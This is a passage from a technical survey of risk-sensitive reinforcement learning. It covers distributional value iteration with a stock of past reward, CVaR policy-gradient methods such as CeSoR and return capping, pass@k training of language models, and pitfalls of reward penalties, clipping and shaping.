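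If the agent knows its stock c, it can choose the action with the highest E[f(c + G)]. The prediction must also take the stock as an input, because the stock affects what the agent will do later. In the game, for example, an agent can end with 5 only if it aims for 5 rather than 3. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lim and Malik that uses the stock to choose actions but predicts returns from the state alone. According to Moghimi and Ku, that work focuses on the special case in which some policy that ignores the stock is optimal for CVaR.

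### Distributional value iteration

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the stock with the distributional Bellman equation. Their method, *distributional value iteration*, stores a distribution of the return still to come for every combination of state and stock, and improves it in rounds:

1. For each action, combine the possible rewards with the stored distributions at the next state and the updated stock.
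2. Add the current stock to each resulting distribution and score it with the designer's objective.
3. Store the distribution of the best-scoring action, without the stock.

In a task of fixed length, the method reaches an optimal result after as many rounds as the task has steps, whatever distributions it starts from. The objective no longer needs the translation property, because the score now includes the past reward.

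The two remaining conditions ensure that an improvement later in the episode is still an improvement when evaluated from an earlier step. An earlier step can lead to several states at random, so the objective must be indifferent to mixtures, which CVaR is not. Evaluating from an earlier step also multiplies the later return by γ, so the objective must be *indifferent to discounting*, meaning that if one distribution scores at least as well as another, it must still do so when every return is multiplied by γ.

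The discounting condition can fail when the designer wants a final stock of at least 1. Suppose that γ = ½, the starting stock is 0, and the first step gives no reward. At the second step, the agent can take a certain reward of 1.5 or toss a coin for a reward of 3 or nothing. Before discounting, the certain reward appears to meet the target every time. Discounted to the start, it is worth only 0.75 and always falls short, while the coin toss meets the target half the time, when it yields 1.5.

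Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that an objective that violates either condition can lead the agent to an inferior policy, even if the agent starts with perfect knowledge of the optimal return distributions.

Their guarantee for endless discounted tasks also requires that the score change at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between distributions. The remaining error then shrinks by a factor of γ with each round. But expected utilities are the only scores that both meet this condition and are indifferent to mixtures, and the designer could already turn the suitable ones into ordinary rewards by adding the stock. Whether the method can optimise anything else in endless tasks is an open question.

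In tasks of fixed length, the method does cover an objective that no reward can express: *no negative return is acceptable*. Under this rule, a policy scores 1 if its final stock is certain to be zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The rule is indifferent to mixtures because a mixture is acceptable only if all its parts are. In the two-payment game with a starting stock of −1, the return must be at least 1, so only the safe action is acceptable after a payment of 0, and both actions are acceptable after a payment of 2. The method therefore finds one of the two plans that always meet this requirement.

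The practical gain is small. Suppose the designer instead rewards the agent for ending with a stock of zero or more, which is a threshold objective. The agent then maximises the probability of ending that way. If any policy can satisfy the rule, a policy that maximises this probability does too, and if none can, all policies tie under the rule. So ordinary rewards already lead to a policy that is optimal under the rule. They only fail to score policies as the rule does, because the rule treats a 1% chance of a loss as being as bad as a certain loss.

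### The DηN agent

To test these ideas with a neural network, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN (pronounced "din"), which adds the stock to an existing quantile network called QR-DQN. It chooses the action with the highest E[f(c + G)], so it only handles expected utilities. During training, they drew the starting stock at random so the agent would learn to act well from many stocks.

Most of the tests used 4 × 4 grids, with 30 training runs per setting and 200 evaluation episodes per run. In one grid, the agent received a reward of 2 for each step in one corner and −1 for each step in another. It had to make its discounted return as close as possible to a target set through the starting stock.

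| Desired return | 7.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 | −6.00 | −8.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average achieved | 6.95 | 4.98 | 3.00 | 1.01 | −1.85 | −3.96 | −5.92 | −7.87 |

With a discount factor of 0.997, few combinations of rewards add up to a whole number. When the requested return was one the agent had already produced, the agent came within about 0.03 of it every time. In another grid, where each step of delay halved the value of a reward, the agent learned to wait until the reward was worth the requested amount.

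In the CVaR experiment, the grid had a safe exit with a reward of 1, and an exit with a reward of 3 next to squares that gave a reward of −2 half the time. Each run trained one agent and used the benchmark search to find a starting stock for each τ. At low τ the agent took the safe exit, and as τ rose it tried for the larger reward more often.

Some episodes returned zero, which is a poor result at any τ. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the predicted distributions used to search for the starting stock. If the stock is badly chosen, the agent may predict that every action will avoid a shortfall, so it moves at random. Meanwhile, dividing a negative stock by γ at every step pushes it further below zero, until no future reward can make up the difference.

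Prediction errors also mattered when the agent had to finish quickly while keeping its return above a limit. The limit was −7, so the agent could walk straight to an exit in three steps and accept a loss of about 6. When the penalty for each unit of shortfall was 50 times the penalty for an extra step, the agent took 3.4 steps on average. When it was 500 times, the agent took 6.0 steps and mostly avoided the loss, even though the limit allowed it. The heavier penalty should hardly have changed the best plan, but it magnified small errors in the predicted shortfall. A designer who raises a penalty to be safe may therefore get an agent that is much more cautious than the objective requires.

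In the video game Pong, the agent had to reach a chosen difference between its score and its opponent's, with later points discounted. The averages come from 12 training runs.

| Desired return | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average achieved | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues think the agent missed the target of 4 because its training data contained too few examples of such high returns. They could not reproduce the other results without *stock editing*, which means replaying each recorded move with many different stocks. This was possible because a move in Pong has the same effect whatever the agent's stock is. They also cut episodes from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, because discounting reduces the value of a point to 0.32 after 25 seconds and to 0.07 after a minute. The experiment therefore shows control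 over a short stretch of play, and the method still has difficulty with long discounted tasks.

### Larger tests

Moghimi and Ku found another use for the predicted distribution. A spectral risk measure can need too many benchmarks for a grid search, but the best benchmarks for a given policy are quantiles of its return, which a quantile network already predicts. Their agent alternates between reading the benchmarks from these predictions and improving its policy. In theory, the score never falls from one round to the next, but the agent may not reach the best policy.

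The predictions also show how cautious the finished policy is at each point in an episode. In one example, an agent that starts with CVaR at level 0.4 in effect uses level 0.5 after one outcome and 0.25 after another. Describing the policy with these risk levels is sound because the agent doesn't use them to choose its policy.

Moghimi and Ku compared their agent with one that applies CVaR again at each step, in a simulated market where prices tend to return to their average. When both were trained at level 0.5, their agent had a CVaR of 0.27 and the stepwise agent had 0.14. At level 0.2, the two had similar CVaRs (−0.21 and −0.17), but their agent earned more on average (0.56 against 0.40).

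They also tested landing a spacecraft in gusty wind, a harder task, with five training runs per agent.

| What the agent optimised | Mean return | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, without past reward in the state | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Mean, with past reward | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| CVaR at 0.2, afresh at each step | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| CVaR at 0.2 of the whole return | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 of the whole return | 31.7 | −2.9 |

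The agent trained only on CVaR did worse on CVaR than two of the agents whose objective included the mean. Moghimi and Ku explain that CVaR ignores good outcomes, so the agent learns little from its successes, and they recommend giving the mean some weight. The explanation is plausible, but CVaR varied so much between training runs (standard deviations of 15 to 32) that the agents' ranking could be partly luck.

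*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) extends the method to continuous actions, such as how much of an asset to buy, and to learning from recorded data alone. In another simulated market, the new agent matched a stepwise agent on CVaR at 0.2 and had a higher expected return. The two agents differed in other ways too, so Moghimi and Ku ran a second comparison that changed only how the agent applied its risk measure. The stepwise version was again more conservative and earned less on average.

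In the largest test of a related method, Moghimi and colleagues compared two agents on 50 Atari games. Both used hyperbolic discounting, but one kept to the preferences it had at the start of the episode, while the other applied them afresh at every step. With three training runs per game, the first agent did better in 39 games, and the median improvement was 18%. The experiment tested consistency over time and did not test risk aversion.

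## Training on the scores of whole episodes

A distributional agent learns to predict returns and uses the predictions to choose actions. *Policy-gradient* methods don't need these predictions. The agent runs complete episodes, scores each one with the designer's formula, and adjusts its policy slightly to make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The score can be any function of the whole episode, such as the square root of its return or a 1 for reaching a target, so the designer doesn't have to split it into per-step rewards.

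### Why any score will do

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish when one differentiates by θ, because they don't depend on it. For any score F, the result is

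∇E[F] = E[ F · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The agent can estimate the right-hand side from a batch of episodes without knowing how the environment works.

In the two-payment game, let F be 1 for a return of at least 3 and 0 otherwise. An agent that remembers the first payment learns two probabilities, p₀ of playing safe after a 0 and p₂ of playing safe after a 2. Its chance of success is 0.4 − 0.2p₀ + 0.3p₂, so training lowers p₀ and raises p₂ until the agent follows the best plan, which succeeds with probability 0.7. Memory is enough to learn this plan when the whole episode is scored, but it was of little use under per-step rewards because none of them ranked the plan first.

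Scoring whole episodes removes the per-step restriction on the reward, but an agent with a memoryless policy still can't tell the two cases apart, so its training ends at "always safe" again, with a chance of 0.5.

The method also handles objectives that are not expected utilities because the score, unlike a reward function fixed in advance, can change with the policy. To maximize the mean minus λ times the variance, the agent can use the earlier score G − λ(G − b)² and reset b to the current policy's mean return for every batch.

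### The gradient for CVaR

For CVaR at level τ, the standard procedure goes back to Tamar and colleagues in 2015:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record their returns.
2. Find q, the τ-quantile of these returns.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. Give each remaining episode the score (G − q)/τ, which is zero or negative, and discarded episodes a score of zero.
5. Average over all N episodes as in the formula above, and change θ a little in that direction.

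The agent thus learns to avoid what it did in its worst episodes, and the effect is stronger the further an episode fell below q. This is equivalent to resetting b to the current quantile in the benchmark search described earlier, then making one small update to the policy.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) gives two reasons why training on only the worst fraction τ of episodes often stalls. First, τ is commonly between 0.01 and 0.05, so the agent discards at least 95% of its experience. Second, the discarded episodes are the ones in which something went well, which Greenberg et al. call *blindness to success*.

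The two-payment game shows this at τ = 0.49. Suppose the agent remembers the first payment, always plays safe after a 2, and gambles 2% of the time after a 0. The quantile q is then 1.

| First payment | Second step | Return | Probability | G − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0 | gamble fails | 0 | 0.006 | −1 |
| 0 | gamble succeeds | 3 | 0.004 | discarded |
| 2 | safe | 3 | 0.5 | discarded |

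Only the failed gambles affect the update, so the agent learns to stop gambling. It settles at a CVaR of 1, although always gambling after a 0 would give 1.16.

Things get worse when the bad returns are all equal. Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a *tail barrier* of width β if the worst fraction β of its returns are identical. If β is larger than τ, every episode in a typical batch is either above q or exactly equal to it, so the gradient is zero and the policy stops changing. They prove that the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

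n · exp(−2N(β − τ)²).

With τ = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Collecting more episodes per update doesn't help, because a larger N makes this bound even smaller.

### The guarded maze

Their main example is a small maze in which reaching the target adds 16 to the total reward and each step subtracts 1, up to a limit of 32. The short route passes a zone where a guard charges a random fee one time in five. The fee averages 32 when it is charged, so the expected fee is 6.4. The short route therefore has the higher mean total reward, but the long route has the better CVaR at 0.05.

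At the start of training, about 70% of episodes took the short route and 10% the long one. The plain CVaR method soon learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-route episodes rose as high as 50%. But no long-route episode was ever among the worst 5%, so none influenced the policy. The worst 5% were instead episodes in which the agent wandered about until it had lost 32 points. After about ten updates, every return in the worst 5% of most batches was −32, and learning stopped.

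Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, builds on the fact that a return depends on both the agent's actions and luck. A cautious agent should practise under bad luck but still learn from actions that worked. CeSoR therefore starts with τ = 1, which gives the ordinary mean, and lowers τ to its target over the first 80% of training, so that successful episodes count early on. Meanwhile, it learns which conditions produce low returns and samples them more often, for instance by making the guard appear more often and impose a larger penalty. It weights the episodes to correct for this distorted sampling.

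Both parts were necessary in the maze. With only the gradual change in τ, the agent learned the short route and never switched to the long one. With only the harder conditions, it still did not learn from its successful episodes.

They also tested CeSoR at τ = 0.01 on two other tasks. In a driving game, where a car has to follow an erratic leader closely without hitting it, CeSoR cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% against the baselines. The plain CVaR method did worse, even on CVaR, than an agent trained on the mean. The other task was to rent servers for a website with rare surges in demand:

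| Agent | Usual number of servers | CeSoR's CVaR cost in comparison | CeSoR's average cost in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mean | 4 | 44% lower | 7% higher |
| Plain CVaR method | 8 | 17% lower | 33% lower |

CeSoR usually rented five servers and added more during a surge, while the plain method always rented eight. An agent trained without its successful episodes thus tends to be too cautious. Greenberg and colleagues found similar problems in distributional agents trained for CVaR. Their method needs a simulator, or at least some control over the training conditions.

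### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but count each return only up to a cap C, so the agent maximises E[min(G, C)]. This is the shortfall objective from the benchmark search, with C as the benchmark. They prove that if C is the τ-quantile of the best policy's returns, any policy that maximises the capped average also has the best CVaR. They add the running total to the state and use the telescoping reward to give the agent the capped return step by step.

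In the game at τ = 0.49, the right cap is 3, and with it the agent learns to gamble after a 0. But nobody knows the right cap in advance, so Mead and colleagues move the cap C towards the quantile of the latest batch and never let it fall below a chosen minimum. The CVaR of any known policy, such as one that does nothing, is a valid minimum.

This method can still get stuck at the same point as the alternating search for b. The gamble is worth taking only if C is above 2.5, but an agent that plays safe after a 0 observes a quantile of 1. No minimum found this way can exceed the best achievable CVaR, which is 1.16.

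In practice the method did well. Mead and colleagues made the guarded maze harder by removing the limit on step costs, and trained six agents with each method:

| Method | Long route | Short route | Never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain CVaR method | 0 | 0 | 6 |

PPO is a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the plain method learned to bet almost nothing, while return capping found a better policy.

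The choice of minimum mattered a lot in the mazes, and the theoretically ideal cap worked worse than a lower one. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap draws the agent to the short route, which is easier to find, and the agent then stops exploring. Under a low cap, route length makes no difference at first. In a simulated Moon landing, they had to take the minimum from an agent already trained on the mean, which required another 400,000 steps of experience.

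Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a quantile term to the CVaR gradient and can let it fade during training. They use quantiles because CVaR is the average of the quantiles below τ, and quantiles allow a form of backward recursion that uses all the data. In their version of the maze, with batches of only 20 episodes, the plain method failed. Return capping earned high returns but did not always find the cautious route, even with the correct cap. The new method found that route quickly in a comparison over ten training runs. It is still unknown whether its quantile part converges from any starting point.

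Each remedy requires something extra. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which studies when to stop a random process and take the reward, notes that CeSoR needs a controllable environment, return capping needs an externally supplied minimum, and Luo and Delage's method needs an additional network. The paper's own method estimates the quantile from each batch and changes the risk level gradually.

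Better gradients still don't give a policy the memory it needs. Muni and colleagues point out that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among memoryless policies. Luo and Delage restrict their search this way for simplicity, but acknowledge that the best policy generally depends on the past. In the two-payment game at τ = ½, no memoryless policy has a CVaR above 1, while the best plan has a CVaR of 1.2. The mazes hardly test memory, because a cautious agent can choose the long route at the start and never needs to know what it has lost so far.

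### Language models

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as a decision process whose state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, with a single reward at the end for success. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the environment is a tree, and in a tree per-step rewards can express any utility of the return. The state therefore usually contains the memory of past rewards that this requires. An exception would be a long task in which the model earns rewards along the way that don't appear in its text.

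Objectives that are not linear in the distribution are still out of reach of any fixed score per answer. A common example is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Compare three models on two problems:

| Success rates | Mean | At least one of two attempts | Both of two attempts |
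|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ½ and ½ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last model's expected score is exactly halfway between those of the other two, whatever fixed scores the designer gives to right and wrong answers on each problem. So it can't be above both, as pass@2 requires, or below both, as a developer who needs every attempt to succeed would want.

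For answers with graded scores, the corresponding objective is the expected maximum score over k attempts, or *max@k*. It gives the most weight to the best outcomes, whereas CVaR averages only the worst. A model that always scores 0.6 has a higher mean than one that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the second model has a higher max@2 (0.75 versus 0.6).

### Scoring attempts as a group

To train on such objectives, developers let the model attempt each problem several (k) times and score the attempts jointly. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) credits each attempt with the best score in the group minus the best score without that attempt. An attempt therefore gets credit only if it scores higher than all the others, so learning is fastest on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts.

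This credit is never negative, which makes training noisy. Tang and colleagues also try subtracting the group's average credit, which reduces the noise but slightly changes the objective to a weighted average of the best and second-best scores. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a different estimate whose credits average to zero, to make training more stable.

Tang and colleagues trained the open model Llama 3.1 70B on programming-contest problems with k = 8. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

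| Training objective | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Mean success, with PPO | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| Pass@8 with average subtracted, with PPO | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

The models trained on pass@8 did worse on the first try but much better with many tries. On a set of easier mathematics problems, the same 70B model gained no clear advantage. It already solved about 90% of them within four attempts, so few were left to learn from.

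*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training on pass@k can lower first-attempt success. On a single problem with success rate p, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 8, this weight is about 3.8 for a problem with a 10% success rate and less than a millionth for one with 90%. Suppose an update raises success on the hard problem from 10% to 11% and lowers it on the easy one from 90% to 85%. Average first-attempt success falls by two percentage points, but average pass@8 rises by almost two, so training on pass@8 favours the update.

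Standard training may not maximise the mean either. GRPO, the algorithm used in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For large groups of right-or-wrong answers, and ignoring GRPO's limits on the size of updates, this weights each problem by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. A problem with a success rate of 1% or 99% counts about five times as much as one with a rate of 50%.

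### Taking risks in order to explore

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, sample n attempts and average over all groups of k, which makes the estimate less noisy. How much more a correct answer scores than a wrong one depends on how the other attempts turned out. In the simplest version, with n = 4 and k = 2, the difference is 1/3 if one answer is correct, 1/6 if two are, and zero if three are.

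They describe a larger k as more tolerant of risk, because a failed attempt does little harm as long as another succeeds. This should encourage a model to try unusual approaches, which matters most on problems it can hardly solve. They tested the idea on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, with 16 attempts per problem. One baseline was an entropy bonus, a standard way to encourage exploration by rewarding randomness. The figures are percentages of held-out mathematics problems solved and of puzzles solved in an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, averaged over three training runs.

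| Training objective | Mathematics, 1 attempt | Mathematics, 16 attempts | Puzzles, 1 attempt | Puzzles, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 22.2 | 42.6 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Mean success with entropy bonus | 20.9 | 44.0 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Pass@16, Tang and colleagues' method | 19.5 | 44.8 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Pass@8 | 20.7 | 48.4 | 26.7 | 44.5 |

Mathematics showed the usual trade-off. On the puzzles, training on pass@8 gave far better results even for a single attempt. By the time progress stopped, the model trained on mean success had found a solution to only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% for the model trained on pass@8. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. A designer who cares only about the mean may therefore still do better by training on another objective for a while.

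Walder and Karkhanis tried this by using k = 8 for the first 1,500 updates and k = 1 after that. The resulting model did better than a model trained on the mean throughout when given several attempts, and no worse when given a single attempt. CeSoR's schedule follows a similar logic, but it moves from risk-neutral to cautious instead of from risk-seeking to risk-neutral. In both cases the agent has to discover good behaviour before a stricter objective can select for it.

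### Tail risk and human feedback

Developers often train language models on a reward estimated from people's comparisons between answers. A developer worried about rare, very bad answers might maximise the CVaR of that reward instead of its mean. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) shows that wrong comparisons are more harmful when maximising CVaR than when maximising the mean. CVaR gives the worst outcomes up to 1/τ times their normal weight, so it can magnify errors in their estimated reward by up to the same factor.

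One paper studies an agent that receives one comparison per episode, while an adversary may reverse up to C of the K answers. Its bound on the total loss in CVaR during learning has two main parts. The part due to ordinary uncertainty grows with √(K/τ), and the part due to reversed answers grows with C/τ. At τ = 0.05, the first part is about 4.5 times as large as it is for the mean, and the second is about 20 times as large.

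The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still very uncertain, because a false answer has the most influence there. It sets each weight before it receives the answer. In simulations of four kinds of attack, the agent lost less than one that weighted all comparisons equally. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the adversary's budget C is known, which developers of language models can rarely count on.

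## What follows for writing and learning rewards

A designer who wants a more cautious agent will usually try changing the reward first, because that is easier than changing the state or the learning algorithm. Ido Greenberg, the first author of the CeSoR paper, argues against relying on this in his essay *Reward Is Not Enough for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The title's claim is true when the risk is a low total reward, but a reward is enough for some other kinds of risk.

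### Penalties and curved rewards

Suppose a designer replaces each payment with its square root. Payments of 2 and 2 then score 2.83, while payments of 4 and 0 score 2. Both sequences total 4, and if both are certain, neither involves any risk. So the new reward favours even payments, which is different from favouring safe totals.

Taking the square root of each step's reward can even make the agent less cautious. Suppose it must choose between a certain reward of 4 followed by 0, and a gamble that gives 2 at each of two steps with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The certain option scores √4 = 2 and the gamble scores 0.8 × 2√2 ≈ 2.26, so the agent gives up a certain total of 4 for an 80% chance of the same total. The score also depends on the length of a time step, since a reward of 4 scores 2 if it arrives in one step and 4 if it is spread evenly over four.

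Doubling every loss has a similar fault. An investment that costs 3 now and certainly returns 5 later has a total reward of 2. With the loss doubled, it scores −6 + 5 = −1, so the agent chooses to do nothing.

A penalty works when the designer wants to avoid an event that can be detected from the state. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of C for a crash, which ends the trip. Its expected return is the expected distance in kilometres minus C times the probability of a crash. This is exactly the right objective if the designer can say how many kilometres of driving are worth one crash. The penalty is the same whatever happened earlier in the trip, so the agent needs no memory of past rewards and no special algorithm.

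Some aims that sound like aversion to bad totals are really of this kind. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin and wants to avoid going broke within a given number of bets. They argue that limiting the variance, or optimising a quantile or CVaR, is the wrong approach here, and a small case shows why:

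| Starting money | Chance of going broke within three bets | Variance of winnings | CVaR of winnings at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 62.5% | 2 | −1 |
| $10 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |

Both risk measures prefer the position in which the gambler will probably go broke. Di Castro and colleagues respond by fitting a custom risk function to simulated games. A fixed penalty for reaching zero would be simpler, and it would express the aim exactly if the state included the gambler's money and the number of bets left.

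Designers often have several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single per-step reward ranks all policies as the designer does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Except in trivial cases, this means no per-step reward can give the full ranking for "safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker" or "as fast as possible once expected safety reaches a set level". In a finite task, a designer who needs only the best policy under "safety first" can make it optimal by giving safety a large enough weight, although the weighted sum still ranks some worse policies in the wrong order.

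### Testing a reward by the gambles it accepts

How large should the crash penalty be? Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest finding out which gambles a reward accepts. The designer picks a safe default, such as leaving the car parked, and a risky alternative that can succeed or fail. The next step is to find the probability of success p at which the two are equally good:

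G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

People can then judge whether they would take that gamble.

For the car above, take a trip of 10 km and a crash halfway. Parking is worth 0, success 10 and the crash 5 − C, so parking and driving tie when p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10. That ratio is the number of successful trips per crash. Multiplying it by 10 km and adding the 5 km before the crash gives C kilometres per crash, and the answer is the same for any trip length. With a reward of 1 per kilometre and a crash penalty of 100, the car would therefore choose to drive rather than stay parked even if it crashed every 101 km, though the penalty may look severe next to the reward.

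Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten, including one on a racing game, gave enough detail to calculate how high a crash rate their reward functions would allow. Seven of the nine functions ranked a trip that ends in a crash halfway above staying parked, so no crash rate would be too high. The other two ranked parking above a guaranteed crash, but even the stricter one would still rank driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error.

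One defence of lenient rewards is that under a heavy penalty an unskilled agent correctly learns not to drive, and then never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving gets better. CeSoR changes τ gradually for the same reason. In both cases the designer decides on the true objective beforehand and uses the lenient version only temporarily, to help training.

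Most teams seem to choose their rewards by trial and error. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards had adjusted them until the agent behaved well enough. A reward chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used during the adjustments. An agent that trains for longer might learn to crash in ways the reward had always allowed.

The designer can also check whether a per-step reward is adequate at all by repeating the same test after different past totals. In the two-payment game, suppose the risky action pays 3 with probability p. The designer judges how high p must be for the gamble to be as good as a sure 1.

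| Aim | After a first payment of 0 | After a first payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Highest E[√G] | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Return of at least 3 | 0 | 1 |

Under a per-step reward the two answers are always equal, because the agent is in the same state both times. If the two answers differ for the people whose interests matter, the state has to include the stock. If the two answers are equal but rise with the stakes, exponential utility may fit. At λ = 0.5, doubling both prizes raises the required probability from 0.51 to 0.67, whereas for the mean it stays at 0.33.

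CVaR and variance objectives violate independence, so the designer has to ask another question to detect them. The designer can add the same chance of some third result to both options and ask whether the preference between them changes. If it does, no fixed score per episode can represent these preferences.

### Changes that preserve the mean but not the distribution

Replacing a random reward with its average for the current state and action doesn't change any policy's expected return, but it removes the randomness within each step. Suppose the designer of the two-payment game adds the stock to the state, sets a target of 3, and replaces the risky payment with its mean of 1.2. Both actions then appear to succeed after a first payment of 2, with totals of 3 and 3.2, and both appear to fail after a first payment of 0. The best apparent chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The agent also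 no longer has a reason to prefer any of the four plans, so its real chance of success could be anything from 0.2 to 0.7.

Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, work through a shop with room for two items. It faces random demand over two periods, and an order of two items costs 8 in all. Each sale brings in 8, so the first period ends with a profit of −8, 0 or 8. The simplified reward records the average, 0, every time. The best policy for the mean stays the same, and so does its expected profit of 6.56, but the highest chance of reaching a given profit changes a lot:

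| Target profit | With the real rewards | With averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.6875 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |

The easiest remedy is to leave random rewards random, but some methods don't allow this. For example, a standard formula for the variance of the return requires the current state to determine the reward. For such cases, *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) builds a larger task in which each state records the last transition: the old state, the action, the reward and the new state. The larger task gives the recorded reward one step late, divided by the discount factor γ to make up for the delay. The paper proves that every memoryless policy in the original task has a counterpart in the new one with the same return distribution.

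A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 possible rewards then needs up to 10 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 states, plus 10 starting states. In the two-payment game, the recorded reward is also the running total, but in longer tasks it is only the latest payment, so an agent with a target total still needs the stock.

**Clipping**, which cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, can change even the mean. If the designer clips payments at 2, the risky action is worth 0.8 on average instead of 1.2, and an ordinary agent switches to always choosing the safe action. If the designer clips them at 1 before adding them to the stock, no total can exceed 2, and an agent with a target of 3 never receives a reward. Dividing all payments by the same number is harmless if the designer also divides the target by that number or multiplies λ by it.

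**Shaping** adds extra rewards to guide learning, such as rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane. Knox and colleagues counted 13 of the 19 driving publications that used it. None of the eight they examined closely separated the extra rewards from the true ones or explained why the best policy would stay the same. With a stock, this kind of shaping does further damage, because an agent that is short of its target can make up the difference by staying in the centre of its lane.

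*Potential-based* shaping is safer. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be a guess at how much reward is still to come. Each step then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state. Over an episode of T steps these extras telescope to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the last state has a potential of zero, potential-based shaping lowers the return of every episode from a given starting state by the same amount, Φ(first state). This shifts the return distribution without changing its shape, so the mean, quantiles and CVaR fall by that amount for every policy, the variance stays the same, and exponential utility ranks policies as before. If the objective applies a threshold or a square root to the return, the designer has to add Φ(first state) to the starting stock to offset this shift.

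This can fail in two ways. If episodes start in states with different potentials, the shift varies between them. Suppose every episode returns 5, but half start in a state with potential 0 and half in a state with potential 10. The shaped returns are 5 and −5, so a policy whose return had no variance now has a variance of 25. If a time limit ends an episode in a state whose potential isn't zero, the shift also depends on that state, so even the policy with the highest mean return can change.

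Shaping also affects the running total during the episode. With the starting stock raised by Φ(first state), the update rule that Ávila Pires and colleagues use gives

(c + Φ(s) + r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))/γ = (c + r)/γ + Φ(s′).

So the shaped stock is always the true stock plus the potential of the current state. In the two-payment game, suppose the state before the choice has a potential of 1.2, the other states have 0, and the target is 3. After a first payment of 2, the shaped stock is −3 + 2 + 1.2 = 0.2, as if the agent had already reached the target, although the risky action could still leave it with a total of 2. If the designer gives a bonus as soon as the stock reaches zero, the agent receives it too early and has no reason to play safe. The telescoping reward from the section on the stock still works, because it subtracts the 1 again if the stock falls back below zero. Computing the stock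 from the original payments alone, without the shaping rewards, is less error-prone.

Shaping can, however, change measures based on single-step rewards. In the same example, it raises the reward volatility of "always safe", measured around the average reward per step, from 1 to 3.88, although the returns are the same.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

The usual tool for fitting a reward to people's comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is

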